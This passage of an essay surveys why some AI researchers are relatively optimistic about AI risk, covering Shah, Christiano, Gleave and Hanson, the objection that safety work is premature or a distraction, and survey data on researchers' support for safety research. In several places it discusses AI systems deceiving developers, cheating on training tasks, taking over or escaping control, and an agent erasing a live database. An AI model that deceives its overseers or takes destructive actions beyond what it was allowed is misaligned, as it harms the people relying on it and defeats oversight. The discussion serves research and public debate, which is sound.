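The estimate covers only AI systems that pursue their own goals against humanity's. It excludes misuse and a slower loss of control, in which AI gradually comes to run the economy without deceiving anyone, a possibility Shah took seriously. He also imagined a world in which the AI safety field vanished but its existing work and conscientious AI researchers remained, so companies were not left entirely to the market.

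A 90% chance that AI will be safe also leaves a 10% chance of extinction. Shah called himself an optimist compared with other alignment researchers, but thought he might be a pessimist compared with the general public.

He gave most weight to gradual progress, meaning that the steps would be small, though they might follow one another quickly. He pictured an AI twice as capable as a human, then one three times as capable, then four. He would be pretty worried if developers spent a few months with the first of these and then suddenly deployed one 10,000 times as capable. He put the chance of doom at about 70% if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, though he trusted that number even less than his others.

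Shah expected that, with gradual progress, AI would fail in lesser ways before it failed in ways that could cause extinction, and that researchers would learn from the lesser failures. He gave the example of fairness, which attracted a great deal of research after someone noticed that AI systems treated people unfairly. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, and he thought they were right to do so because the benefits outweighed the harm.

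Bergal asked whether developers might mistake an attempt at deception for an ordinary malfunction. Shah had no particular argument to rule that out. But he believed a catastrophe would almost certainly involve deception, and he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an AI in a lesser deception first.

She also asked whether competition would push companies to ignore such warnings. He doubted it, because extinction would be as bad for the winner of a race as for everyone else. That gives developers a strong reason for caution if they believe in the danger. A developer who considers the risk negligible, as LeCun does, would give extinction almost no weight when deciding whether to race.

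Shah's remaining reasons were more tentative. He expected that systems trained on a wide variety of tasks would learn concepts that people use, such as objects, causes and deception, which would make them easier to interpret. For example, a researcher might find a part of a network that responds whenever one person in a dialogue is deceiving another. He also doubted that future AI would consist of a fixed goal attached to a general intelligence, as many arguments for the risk assume. People do not work that way, and others can persuade them to change their goals. He admitted that this mostly weakened his confidence in the arguments for danger and did not show that AI would be safe.

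#### Paul Christiano and Adam Gleave

Christiano worked on alignment at OpenAI and co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he said safety was worth working on because the risk was large, few people were addressing it and progress was possible. He estimated that AI would reduce the expected value of the future by about 10%, and thought a concerted effort could halve that loss.

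His optimism began with the general observation that very few problems can be serious enough to remove a tenth of all value. If twenty problems each removed a tenth of what remained, only about 12% would be left. So he thought people should presume that any particular problem is less serious than that, and then see whether the evidence changes their minds.

He also counted several "saving throws", a term from games for a dice roll that lets a player escape harm. There may be no serious problem, a modest effort may solve it, or people may agree not to build the dangerous systems. If each had an even chance of working and they were independent, all three would fail only one time in eight. But they may well not be independent, because developers who fail to see a danger will neither make the effort nor sign the agreement.

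Christiano expected researchers who were unworried in 2019 to recognize the problem eventually. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) reports that he thought the evidence did not yet justify confident pessimism. These researchers might therefore become worried as human-level AI approached.

Gleave, another doctoral student at Berkeley, was more divided. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, he gave a 10% chance that the safety problem was so hard that probably nothing could be done, which was roughly his understanding of the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers are among the most pessimistic in the field. He gave a 20 to 30% chance that developers would solve the problem by default unless they were completely careless. In the remaining 60 to 70% of cases, work like his own might make a difference.

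He put the chance that advanced AI would pose a significant risk of harm without a dedicated effort at 60 to 70%. The effort might reduce that to 30 or 40%, or to between 10 and 20% at best. He also said he was "reasonably optimistic" about a world without a safety community. This can be consistent with his estimates, because a significant risk of harm may not lead to harm. If "significant" meant a one-in-ten chance of disaster, a 65% chance of facing such a risk would amount to a 6.5% chance of disaster.

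By his own estimate, about 40% of Gleave's optimism came from finding the traditional arguments for the risk unconvincing. About as much came from expecting AI researchers to work on the problems unprompted, and to do more as the problems came closer. Some of the work had commercial uses. Developers were finding that they could not write every goal as a formula, so more of them were turning to imitation learning, in which a system copies what people do. He thought most safety research came from people who had never heard of the AI safety field and simply wanted a robot to do what they asked.

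Gleave criticised AI researchers for neglecting reliability. Systems that had beaten professionals at complicated games could still fail in surprising ways, and he thought the field had "almost gotten obsessed with producing flashy results". He trusted other branches of engineering more because they concentrate on building reliable systems. He thought AI researchers would probably not do the same until they faced strong commercial or other outside pressure. He said self-driving cars had a reasonably good record, but that the dangers are obvious in that field. He therefore expected some version of the first premise to hold eventually, but uncomfortably late.

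Shah, Christiano and Gleave are relative optimists, but they do not dismiss existential risk. All three worked on AI safety and wanted others to do so. Gleave later co-founded FAR.AI, a non-profit for safety research.

#### Reasons outside computer science

Bergal noticed that many of the interviewees' reasons were not especially technical, although most of them were technical researchers. Whether companies stop to correct a broken system, or patch it and release it again, is a question about people and institutions, and she suggested that economists or sociologists might answer it better than safety researchers. Her impression was that researchers at MIRI expected fast and possibly sudden progress, and thought developers would have an incentive to patch a broken system and carry on.

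Shah's knowledge of machine learning gives him some authority on whether networks will become easier to interpret, but less on how a company will behave when a repair delays a product. He acknowledged this, telling AI Impacts that historical case studies of new technologies, or studies of how AI researchers handle problems, could change his mind. Christiano said something similar about watching how institutions solve comparable problems. Bergal proposed looking for cases in which technology companies had corrected software against their short-term financial interest.

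### What Shah and Christiano say now

Shah now leads research on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In 2023 he appeared on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Its *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* lists "planes don't crash" among the observations that made him a little more optimistic. But he also said that humanity knowing how to align a model is not enough, because managers must choose the right methods and their companies must have the practical knowledge to apply them.

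In his most recent long interview, recorded on 4 December 2025 and released in June 2026, Shah told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had seen no compelling argument that AI will turn against people by default. Speaking for himself rather than for Google, he said the possibility was plausible enough to justify a significant effort to prevent it, but he expected developers to see many of the problems in advance.

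One of Shah's arguments concerns the length of training tasks. Developers might train a system on tasks that take a week or a month, so a system that learns to cheat will most likely learn to get a high score within that time. A plan to take over the world would require a much longer-term goal. Shah accepted that a habit of cheating on short tasks might carry over to long ones, and said that no argument rules this out.

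He took little comfort from the good behaviour of present models. He had worried from the start that people would be unable to follow the reasoning of systems far more capable than themselves, and current systems are not capable enough to test that. Developers can practise on related problems, but at some point their methods will have to work for the first time on a system that could succeed in taking over.

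He also said that safety competes with other priorities inside a company. DeepMind did not need a safety team, he said, and pays for one because it cares. But a model such as Gemini must meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including speed and the number of languages it supports, and improving one can unexpectedly damage another. The company can therefore make only a few safety improvements at a time, and he advised outsiders to treat AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile. When a problem appears after release, developers mostly adjust filters outside the model because these are easier to change, though he added that filters cannot solve everything. Such a filter looks more like a patch than like the corrections he predicted in 2019.

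He favours remedies that come largely from outside the companies. He would like independent auditors with enough access to study a company's practices in detail, and supervision like central banks' monitoring of commercial banks. He also likes public scorecards, since a trusted one might let companies compete to advertise themselves as the safest. That would give them a commercial reason to be safe, but it would depend on someone else comparing them. His favourite scorecard, AI Lab Watch, was the work of one person, who may not have worked on it full-time.

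Christiano has become more alarmed. In September 2026, he backed a warning of possible human extinction from a researcher at Anthropic, saying that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Semafor). He had already considered the risk large in 2019, so how soon he thinks it could happen is more striking. He had been optimistic partly because he expected researchers to grow more worried as the evidence accumulated and then act on it, but a loss of control in the very near term would leave them little time to do so.

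## The view that dedicated safety research is premature or a distraction

Some critics think safety researchers started too soon. Others object that work on existential risk takes attention and money away from harms that AI already causes. People often treat these two objections as one, although they lead to different advice. Suppose a foundation has set aside $10 million for research on controlling superintelligent machines. If the research is premature, the foundation should invest the money until someone knows what such machines look like, but if the research is a distraction, it should spend the money today, perhaps on finding out whether hiring software discriminates against older applicants.

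### Robin Hanson's case for waiting

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a former AI researcher, argued for waiting in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He accepts that AI will one day deserve a good deal of effort, but he thinks people should usually wait until a technology exists in some substantial form before they try to solve its problems, because they will then know more and have more to spend. Invested at 5% a year, $1 million grows to about $11 million in 50 years.

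The main exception Hanson discusses is a scenario called "foom", which he used to debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI. In it, a single AI suddenly becomes far more capable than everything else on Earth, and nobody can influence it afterwards. All useful work would have to happen before that moment, and would have to start now because nobody can predict when it will come.

He illustrates the difference by supposing that human-level AI will take 200 years on average. If it depends on one unpredictable breakthrough, it has a one-in-200 chance of arriving in any given year, including next year, which he considers high enough to justify preparing. If it depends on thousands of small advances, it might take 10% more or less than 200 years, so there is almost no chance that it will arrive next year. The case for starting early therefore depends on how "lumpy" progress is, meaning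 how much of it comes in a few big jumps.

Hanson thinks innovation mostly comes from many small advances rather than a few big ones. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800 onwards. In every academic field, the most cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was better than the trend over time predicted, but roughly as good as expected for the computing power it used. He expects intelligence to consist of many specialised tools, so no team could get far ahead with one insight.

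Hanson (2022) argues in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* that people already know how to deal with a loss of control. If an AI that schedules cars for a taxi firm stopped sending them to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI in charge of a whole company or army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies. But human managers and generals also seize control sometimes, and Hanson thinks competition and liability insurance would limit the harm from AI as they do now. He sees little value in planning how to control AI long before anyone knows in detail how it will do such jobs. The taxi example relies on stranded passengers complaining, so it is less reassuring about an AI whose failures nobody notices.

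Many people who worry about AI no longer expect foom, and Hanson told AI Impacts that he had not heard many other reasons for starting safety research early. He had discussed one possible reason with Christiano, whom he understood to be arguing that the smarter an agent is, the harder it is for an employer to keep it working in the employer's interest. Hanson replied that economic research on employers and agents does not show this. By Hanson's account, Christiano answered that he had meant something else and was worried about who would end up with the wealth. Hanson could not see why that required an early start either.

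He did not want all the research to stop. He thought someone always has to think about a problem to judge when to work on it, and that 100 people, or even 10, would probably be enough. He also said it was a fine time to work on computer security and deepfakes, because those problems already existed. He was more concerned that many thousands of people who care about the future talk mainly about AI risk. He would rather see a book on 20 possible futures with one chapter on AI risk. He feared that false alarms would teach the public to ignore a real one. He said enthusiasts had been announcing the age of space colonisation for 50 years, and few people still listened.

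### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who taught AI at Stanford and worked on it at Google before joining the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known version of the argument in late February 2015. He told the website Fusion, in an interview that Splinter republished as *The case against killer robots*, that he did not worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. People might settle there one day, but nobody had yet set foot on the planet, so nobody could do anything useful about the problem. He saw no "realistic path" from the AI he worked on to the catastrophe that Musk and Stephen Hawking feared.

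Ng repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016, where he also predicted that robots would take people's jobs (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). He told Stanford News that general intelligence might be hundreds or thousands of years away.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed experiments, and so showed that researchers can work on a problem even if it is distant.

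More recently, in February 2025, Ng argued in his newsletter, The Batch, that AI is a general-purpose technology, neither safe nor unsafe in itself, and that any harm depends on what people do with it. He wanted to stamp out harmful uses such as deepfake pornography, but preferred the term "responsible AI" to "AI safety". This view is close to the "tool" outlook that Field describes, and someone could hold it even if AGI were due next year.

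### The reply that a field takes years to build

Many safety researchers answer that someone has to lay the foundations, as Gleave put it, and train people before the problem becomes urgent. A student who begins a doctorate today may need ten years before she can supervise students of her own. Hanson replied that this was like asking people in the year 1000 to build an academic field to study nuclear war or social media addiction. He thought it made sense to build a field only shortly before people need it.

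His comparison is convincing if AI is centuries away. If a research field takes 20 years to build, waiting does no harm when human-level AI is 200 years away, but researchers are already late if it is 15 years away. Hanson expected it to take at least a century, and Bergal (2019) thought this explained much of his disagreement with people who worry about AI risk. During the interview, she suggested that human-level AI might arrive within 20 years and resemble current neural networks, so researchers could already develop useful methods. Hanson doubted this scenario but had no objection to such work if it were true.

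The philosopher Richard Chappell argues that even a small chance of early arrival is enough to justify safety research now. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* (2026), he suggests that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long. According to Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson also sees some risk, putting the chance of a fast takeoff ending the world at less than 1%. At 0.5%, the expected loss would still be 40 million lives.

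That is a good reason to look for useful work, but it doesn't show that any exists. Hanson also objected that people can rarely anticipate failures without a concrete design. Engineers check a nuclear plant by asking what would happen if a particular pipe burst, which requires a plan of the pipes.

By 2026 the designs of many powerful AI systems exist, and researchers can test the systems. A Replit agent erased a live database, and according to Axios, other agents have acted maliciously on their own. These cases fall far short of a coup, but they are the kind of visible trouble Hanson wanted to wait for. By his own argument, research on how such agents fail is no longer premature.

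His forecast has also become harder to defend. In 2019 he relied partly on the judgement of experienced AI researchers and said he would be very surprised to find one who thought human-level AI was almost here. Christiano, who has that kind of experience, recently warned about the "very near term". Since 2019, AI systems have also passed Davis's story-reading test and won gold medals in mathematics.

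Hanson could still point out that earlier AI booms also produced impressive demonstrations and then faded. If LeCun is right that developers will abandon language models, researchers may also have to redo some of their research on how these models work. But these objections now concern which research will last, and they support delaying work on machines quite unlike today's, not work on the systems that companies already sell.

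### The distraction argument

Ng has also made a version of the distraction argument. In October 2023 he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were encouraging fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI.

The researchers best known for the argument are Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Gebru, Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter directed attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from what companies were already doing. They objected to the exploitation of workers, the taking of data on a huge scale, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They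 wanted laws requiring companies to document and disclose their training data.

Later that year Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published a Scientific American article titled "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype". A Nature editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. In *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, the journalist Albergotti (2026) similarly warned last month that people who blindly believe predictions of extinction will miss real risks, such as economic or social upheaval.

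Talk of extinction could help large AI companies. A product that might end humanity sounds very powerful, which can help attract investors. Strict licensing rules could keep out smaller competitors. And people who worry about what future machines might do may ask fewer questions about a company's recent conduct. These are good reasons to be suspicious when a chief executive warns of catastrophe, but the warning could still be true, and academics with no AI products to sell have issued the same warnings.

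Gebru and Bender object to research on existential risk, but they support efforts to prevent harm from AI. In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres urged researchers to stop trying to build AGI and to build systems for defined tasks, for which people can develop safety protocols. This is similar to Dietterich's wish for systems that engineers can rely on. Gebru and Bender also want regulation, because they do not expect companies to behave well without it. On this point they disagree with LeCun more than many people who fear extinction do. In the AI Impacts survey, a researcher with their views might say that society should prioritise safety research "much more" if she was thinking of the survey's example about bias, or "much less" if she was thinking of its example about long-term existential risks.

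### What extinction stories do to public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

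In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated AI's potential to cause existential and immediate harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how serious it would be.

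The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, raising their rating of AI's capacity to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But the headlines did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people's rating of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

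One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated immediate harms 0.42 points less serious on a ten-point scale. After correction for the study's many comparisons, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect did not recur in the larger third experiment, where the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

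This is good evidence that a few headlines do not distract people from present harms. Hoes is more cautious than the paper's title in a University of Zurich news release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, even complain that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. They found that people become more concerned when they hear about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

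But Gebru and Bender's argument is also about funding and news coverage, which are scarcer than concern. A participant can rate their concern about both kinds of harm at nine out of ten, but money that a foundation spends on one is no longer available for the other. The experiment also began after someone had chosen the headlines, so it could not detect what readers miss when editors print a story about extinction in place of one about faulty facial recognition.

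### Research money and lawmakers

There is less evidence about research money, and most of it is indirect. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review suggests that existential risk has not taken over academic safety research, though it misses much of the alignment literature. Concern about extreme risks can even bring money to other AI research, as when it led the Future of Life Institute to fund Dietterich's work on unfamiliar objects.

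Whether alignment research takes money from research on biased algorithms depends on what the funder would otherwise have done with it. A donor who gives $5 million to alignment research because he fears extinction might have given it to pandemic prevention if he had not heard of AI risk, in which case research on biased algorithms has lost nothing. But when a government agency has a fixed budget for AI research, every grant for one subject leaves less for the rest. Researchers' time is also limited, so a doctoral student who spends five years on superintelligence cannot spend those years on hiring software.

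Governments have often dealt with both kinds of harm in the same document. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some forms of social scoring, regulates AI used in hiring and lending, and places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, required agencies to combat discrimination by algorithms and developers of very large models to report their safety test results.

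The British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 fits the critics' account better. It concentrated on the most advanced models, and more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions, complained in an open letter that it had sidelined the people AI already affected. The summit lasted only two days, so time spent on future models left less time to discuss workers whose managers were already using AI to monitor them. But without warnings of extinction, the government might not have held a summit on AI at all.

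## What large surveys show about support for safety research

In the latest AI Impacts survey, 72% of the researchers wanted society to give safety research more priority. About half put the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment below 10%. Some researchers must belong to both groups, but it is harder to tell how many do and how strong their doubts are.

AI Impacts has asked the question about priority in four survey rounds. Researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, but AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which reports the results, came out only in September 2026.

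| Year of answers | Respondents | Response rate | Want more or much more safety research | Want the same, less or much less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 49% | 51% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 68% | 32% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% | 30% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 72% | 28% |

The shares for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, and the share for 2024 comes from Portfolio. Only some respondents got this question, and 167 answered it in 2016, 263 in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

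The rounds are fairly easy to compare. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022. The first two rounds covered authors at two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the later ones added four more venues. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to the others. An example about bias added in 2023 made no difference to the answers.

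Few researchers want less safety research. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, reports the 2016 answers: 5% said "much less", 6% "less", 41% "about the same", 35% "more" and 12% "much more". (The total wanting more is 47%, two points below the later count, a small difference for a sample of 167.) Even then, most of those who did not want more wanted about the same amount.

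Support rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, too much to be chance, even though the 2016 figure could be off by about eight points either way. The 2022 round ended in early August, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the popularity of chatbots cannot explain the rise. Support has hardly changed since then, and changes of two points may well be noise. But respondents were judging how much priority safety research should have compared with what it had at the time, and there was far more safety research in 2024 than in 2016. Someone who wanted twice as much in 2016 and got it could have answered "about the same" in 2024.

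### The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues

Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report a separate survey from 2019. They wrote to 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 took part. Of these, 68% said AI safety should have more priority. On average, respondents described themselves as moderately familiar with the subject.

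Zhang and colleagues defined safety more loosely than AI Impacts does, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and "better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". This definition includes a lot of work that a company would do anyway to increase its sales, because a system that follows its operator's intentions more closely is also a better product. AI Impacts found the same 68% in 2022 with its stricter definition, so support for safety research does not seem to depend on exactly how safety is defined. But the looser definition makes it difficult to tell whether opinion had already shifted by 2019.

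The respondents also rated how much they trusted various organisations to develop and use AI in the public interest. They had a good deal of trust in international and scientific organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little in Facebook, Chinese technology companies or national militaries. These ratings cover much more than safety research, but the respondents did not expect companies to look after the public interest unprompted.

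### How many doubters want more safety research

In 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, so 49% gave less. With 72% wanting more safety research, the smallest possible overlap is:

49% + 72% − 100% = 21%

At least 21 of every 49 people below the 10% mark, or more than four in ten, want more safety research. If they were as likely to want it as everyone else, about 35% of the whole sample would both fall below the mark and want more safety research. That share cannot exceed 49%, because only 49% of the sample falls below the mark.

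The groups who answered the two questions in 2024 are comparable, because the 51% comes from 1,489 people, nearly everyone in the analysis. Each person answered one of three versions of the extinction question, and Portfolio reports the combined result.

The test's weakness is its 10% cutoff, because a researcher who puts the chance at 8% does not deny the risk. The median answer to the main question was 10% in 2024, up from 5% the year before. The earlier surveys allow a stricter test with a lower cutoff.

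In 2023 every respondent also estimated how likely it was that human-level AI would turn out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" in the long run. Grace and colleagues report that 58% gave this at least a 5% chance, so 42% gave it less. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, the median answer to a similar question was 2%.

In 2023, AI Impacts also asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research, which is close to asking whether others exaggerate the risks. Of the 671 people who answered, 44% said "to a large extent" and another 11% said "almost entirely".

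| Sign of doubt | Year | Share showing it | Share wanting more safety research | Smallest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives extinction or similar disempowerment less than a 10% chance | 2024 | 49% | 72% | 21% |
| Gives an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance | 2023 | 42% | 70% | 12% |
| Gives an extremely bad outcome a 2% chance or less | 2019 | at least 50% | 68% | 18% |
| Thinks people's concerns come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings | 2023 | 55% | 70% | 25% |

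The 2019 survey gives the best evidence about researchers who seriously doubt the risk. Among respondents who put it at 2% or less, more than a third must have wanted more safety research, and the true share is probably much higher. The result about misunderstandings is harder to interpret, because a researcher can believe that films have led the public to fear the wrong things and still fear something else herself.

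This arithmetic doesn't work for people who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so at most 36% gave no chance to the extremely bad ones. Since 30% did not want more safety research, we can be sure that some people who answered zero did want more only if they made up over 30% of respondents, and their true share may be much lower. Comparing each person's answers to both questions would measure the overlap directly. The 2023 data are well suited to this because everyone estimated the chance of an extremely bad outcome, including the 1,329 who answered the question about priority. AI Impacts published a reanalysis of that round, with its code, in December 2024.

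### What the respondents worry about

AI Impacts also asks how much concern each of eleven possible harms deserves over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that in 2024, 83% of respondents thought false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% thought the same of the manipulation of public opinion. Around 70% were this concerned about each of growing inequality, authoritarian control, and dangerous groups acquiring tools such as engineered viruses. Fewer were this concerned about the scenarios closest to existential risk, which were very powerful AI with the wrong goals (46%) and such an AI causing a catastrophe (43%).

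Each person who gets this part of the survey rates all the scenarios, so if 83% are seriously concerned about false information and 57% are not seriously concerned about a catastrophe caused by AI, at least 40% must hold both opinions. Many of the people who want more safety research are probably thinking of harms like false information. Grace and colleagues point out that a high rating is ambiguous, because a person may consider a scenario especially likely, especially disastrous or both.

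Researchers who want more safety research do not necessarily want slower AI progress. AI Impacts asked respondents which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future. In 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. At least 35% of respondents must therefore want more safety research without wanting AI to slow down. The share preferring "much slower" progress rose, however, from 5% to 9% in a year.

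A survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's 2025 report on the future of AI research found something similar. Of 475 respondents, 77% thought it more important to design systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits than to pursue AGI directly. But 70% opposed halting AGI research until people have full control of such systems. About three-quarters also thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, so doubt about AGI was very common in a group that mostly put acceptable risk first. The panel did not ask about funding for safety research, so its results are weak evidence of how much of it the respondents want.

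O'Donovan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk. This doesn't necessarily contradict the AI Impacts survey, in which half of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance, because they were estimating its likelihood, not naming their main concern.

The two results are compatible, because one question was about a person's greatest worry and the other about a probability. A researcher may think extinction unlikely and support work to prevent it, yet worry more about something else. The samples and methods also differed, as Portfolio notes. The other 97% should not all be counted as doubters, since some may consider extinction quite possible and some may never have thought about it. But the 3% figure does show that few researchers have existential risk as their main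 concern. If two-thirds or more of the field wants additional safety research, fear of extinction cannot be the main reason for most of them.

### How they rate the alignment problem

Support is weaker for work on alignment specifically. In 2023, 41% of respondents called the problem in Russell's argument very important, and another 13% put it among the most important problems in the field. In 2016, 39% had rated it very important or higher. More than half of the 2023 respondents also thought it was harder than other problems in AI, including 21% who said "much harder".

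Yet Grace and colleagues found that respondents did not generally consider working on this problem today more valuable than working on other problems in AI. In 2016, 63% thought it was less valuable and only about 8% thought it was more valuable. Opinion has become more favourable since, but in 2023 most respondents still did not consider it more valuable.

Researchers can think a problem is important and hard without wanting to prioritize it. Hanson's reason was that people will know more if they wait. The respondents' own forecasts gave them some grounds for this in 2016, when they expected machines to outperform people at every task by about 2061. But by the end of 2024 the date had moved to 2042, 18 years away, which is close to the time it might take to build a research field. Others may think the problem is so hard that a year's work on it achieves very little. Some may think AI has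 many valuable problems and rate alignment "as valuable" as the others, without opposing work on it.

The 72% comes from a question about the priority of safety research in the broad sense, so it would be wrong to cite it as support for research on controlling superhuman machines. Support falls when researchers have to compare one narrow problem with the others in their field.

None of these questions covers who will do the research if nobody makes a special effort. The closest is a 2023 question about interpretability, in which AI Impacts asked whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 could know the true reasons for a system's choices. This meant that the AI would correctly explain its own decision-making in a way people can understand. Of the respondents, 26% called this very unlikely, another 35% unlikely, and only 20% likely or very likely. They were forecasting the combined result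 of five years of work by companies, universities and safety organisations, so a researcher who believes companies will try hard could still answer "unlikely" because they expect the problem to take longer.

### Criticisms of the surveys

Dietterich declined to take part because he did not want anyone to treat researchers' guesses as a risk analysis, and because he thought many of the questions came from the perspective of people who fear extinction. Grace and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They describe their respondents as experts in AI research who may not be skilled at forecasting, and warn against using the predictions as a reliable guide to the truth. In an online discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the 2023 results, one defender of the survey granted that very few respondents had thought at length about AI's long-term effects.

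This criticism weakens the probability estimates more than the answers about how much priority safety research should get. A computer vision specialist has no particular authority on the chance of human extinction, but she does know which problems her colleagues neglect and which kinds of work win grants. Her opinion that safety deserves more attention draws on what she sees every week, though only in the parts of AI she knows.

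#### Who replies

The response rate has fallen in every round, and in 2024 nine out of ten people invited did not answer. If researchers who care about safety were more likely to reply, the survey would overstate their share. If they were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, a result of 72% would mean a true share of 56%, which is still a majority for more safety research. If they were three times as likely, the true share would be 46%.

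Nobody knows the real ratio. Grace and colleagues checked for nonresponse bias in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes bias from observable differences, such as where people work or how senior they are, less likely, but they could not check the opinions of people who never replied.

The same bias would affect estimates of the overlap between doubt and support in two opposing ways. If people who fear extinction are keener to fill in the survey, the results overstate support for safety research, which makes the smallest possible overlap too large. But they also understate the number of doubters, which makes it too small. The participant in the online discussion argued that missing replies matter less when someone compares the answers to different questions. For example, a keen group of respondents might inflate all eleven ratings of concern,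 but that would not easily explain why false information was rated so far above catastrophe.

Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey. The survey is therefore a poor guide to the opinions of the people whose employers would have to do the safety research.

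#### How the questions are worded

Critics also complain that some of the best-known figures come from a small number of people. Only 149 respondents answered the main question about extinction in 2022. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied in the organization's October 2025 *FAQ* that everyone who completed the survey gave an opinion on outcomes like extinction in two different ways. In 2023, the median answer was 5% for three of the four wordings and 10% for the other. One wording covers only the next 100 years, and Grace argues that the chance over all time can only be equal or higher.

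Her reply deals well with the suspicion that one oddly phrased question produced the result, but it cannot rule out an influence that all four questions share. Respondents who have just read several questions about superhuman machines may take extinction more seriously than they did before, however the next question is worded.

Surveys by other groups have often found more doubt. In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked researchers in computational linguistics whether it was plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 who took part, 64% disagreed. Karger and colleagues asked for the chance that AI would make humanity extinct by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Lower answers are to be expected because these questions are narrower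 in some respects. Karger and colleagues, for example, asked only about extinction and set a deadline. If the AI Impacts wording does push estimates up, there are more doubters than its results suggest, and the overlap between doubt and support for safety research is larger.

Agreement bias is the tendency to give whatever answer a question seems to favor. The question about priority reduces this bias somewhat, because respondents choose a point on a scale from "much less" to "much more" instead of agreeing with a statement. But "more" is still an easy answer. Few people would say that society should do less to prevent road accidents, and AI Impacts does not ask respondents what they would give up in exchange. They answered more cautiously about alignment, which they had to compare with other work. This suggests that some of the 72% would not choose more safety research if it meant less funding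 for something else.

But this kind of bias does not explain the increase since 2016, when "more" was just as comfortable an answer and only about half of respondents chose it.

### Opinion after the summer of 2026

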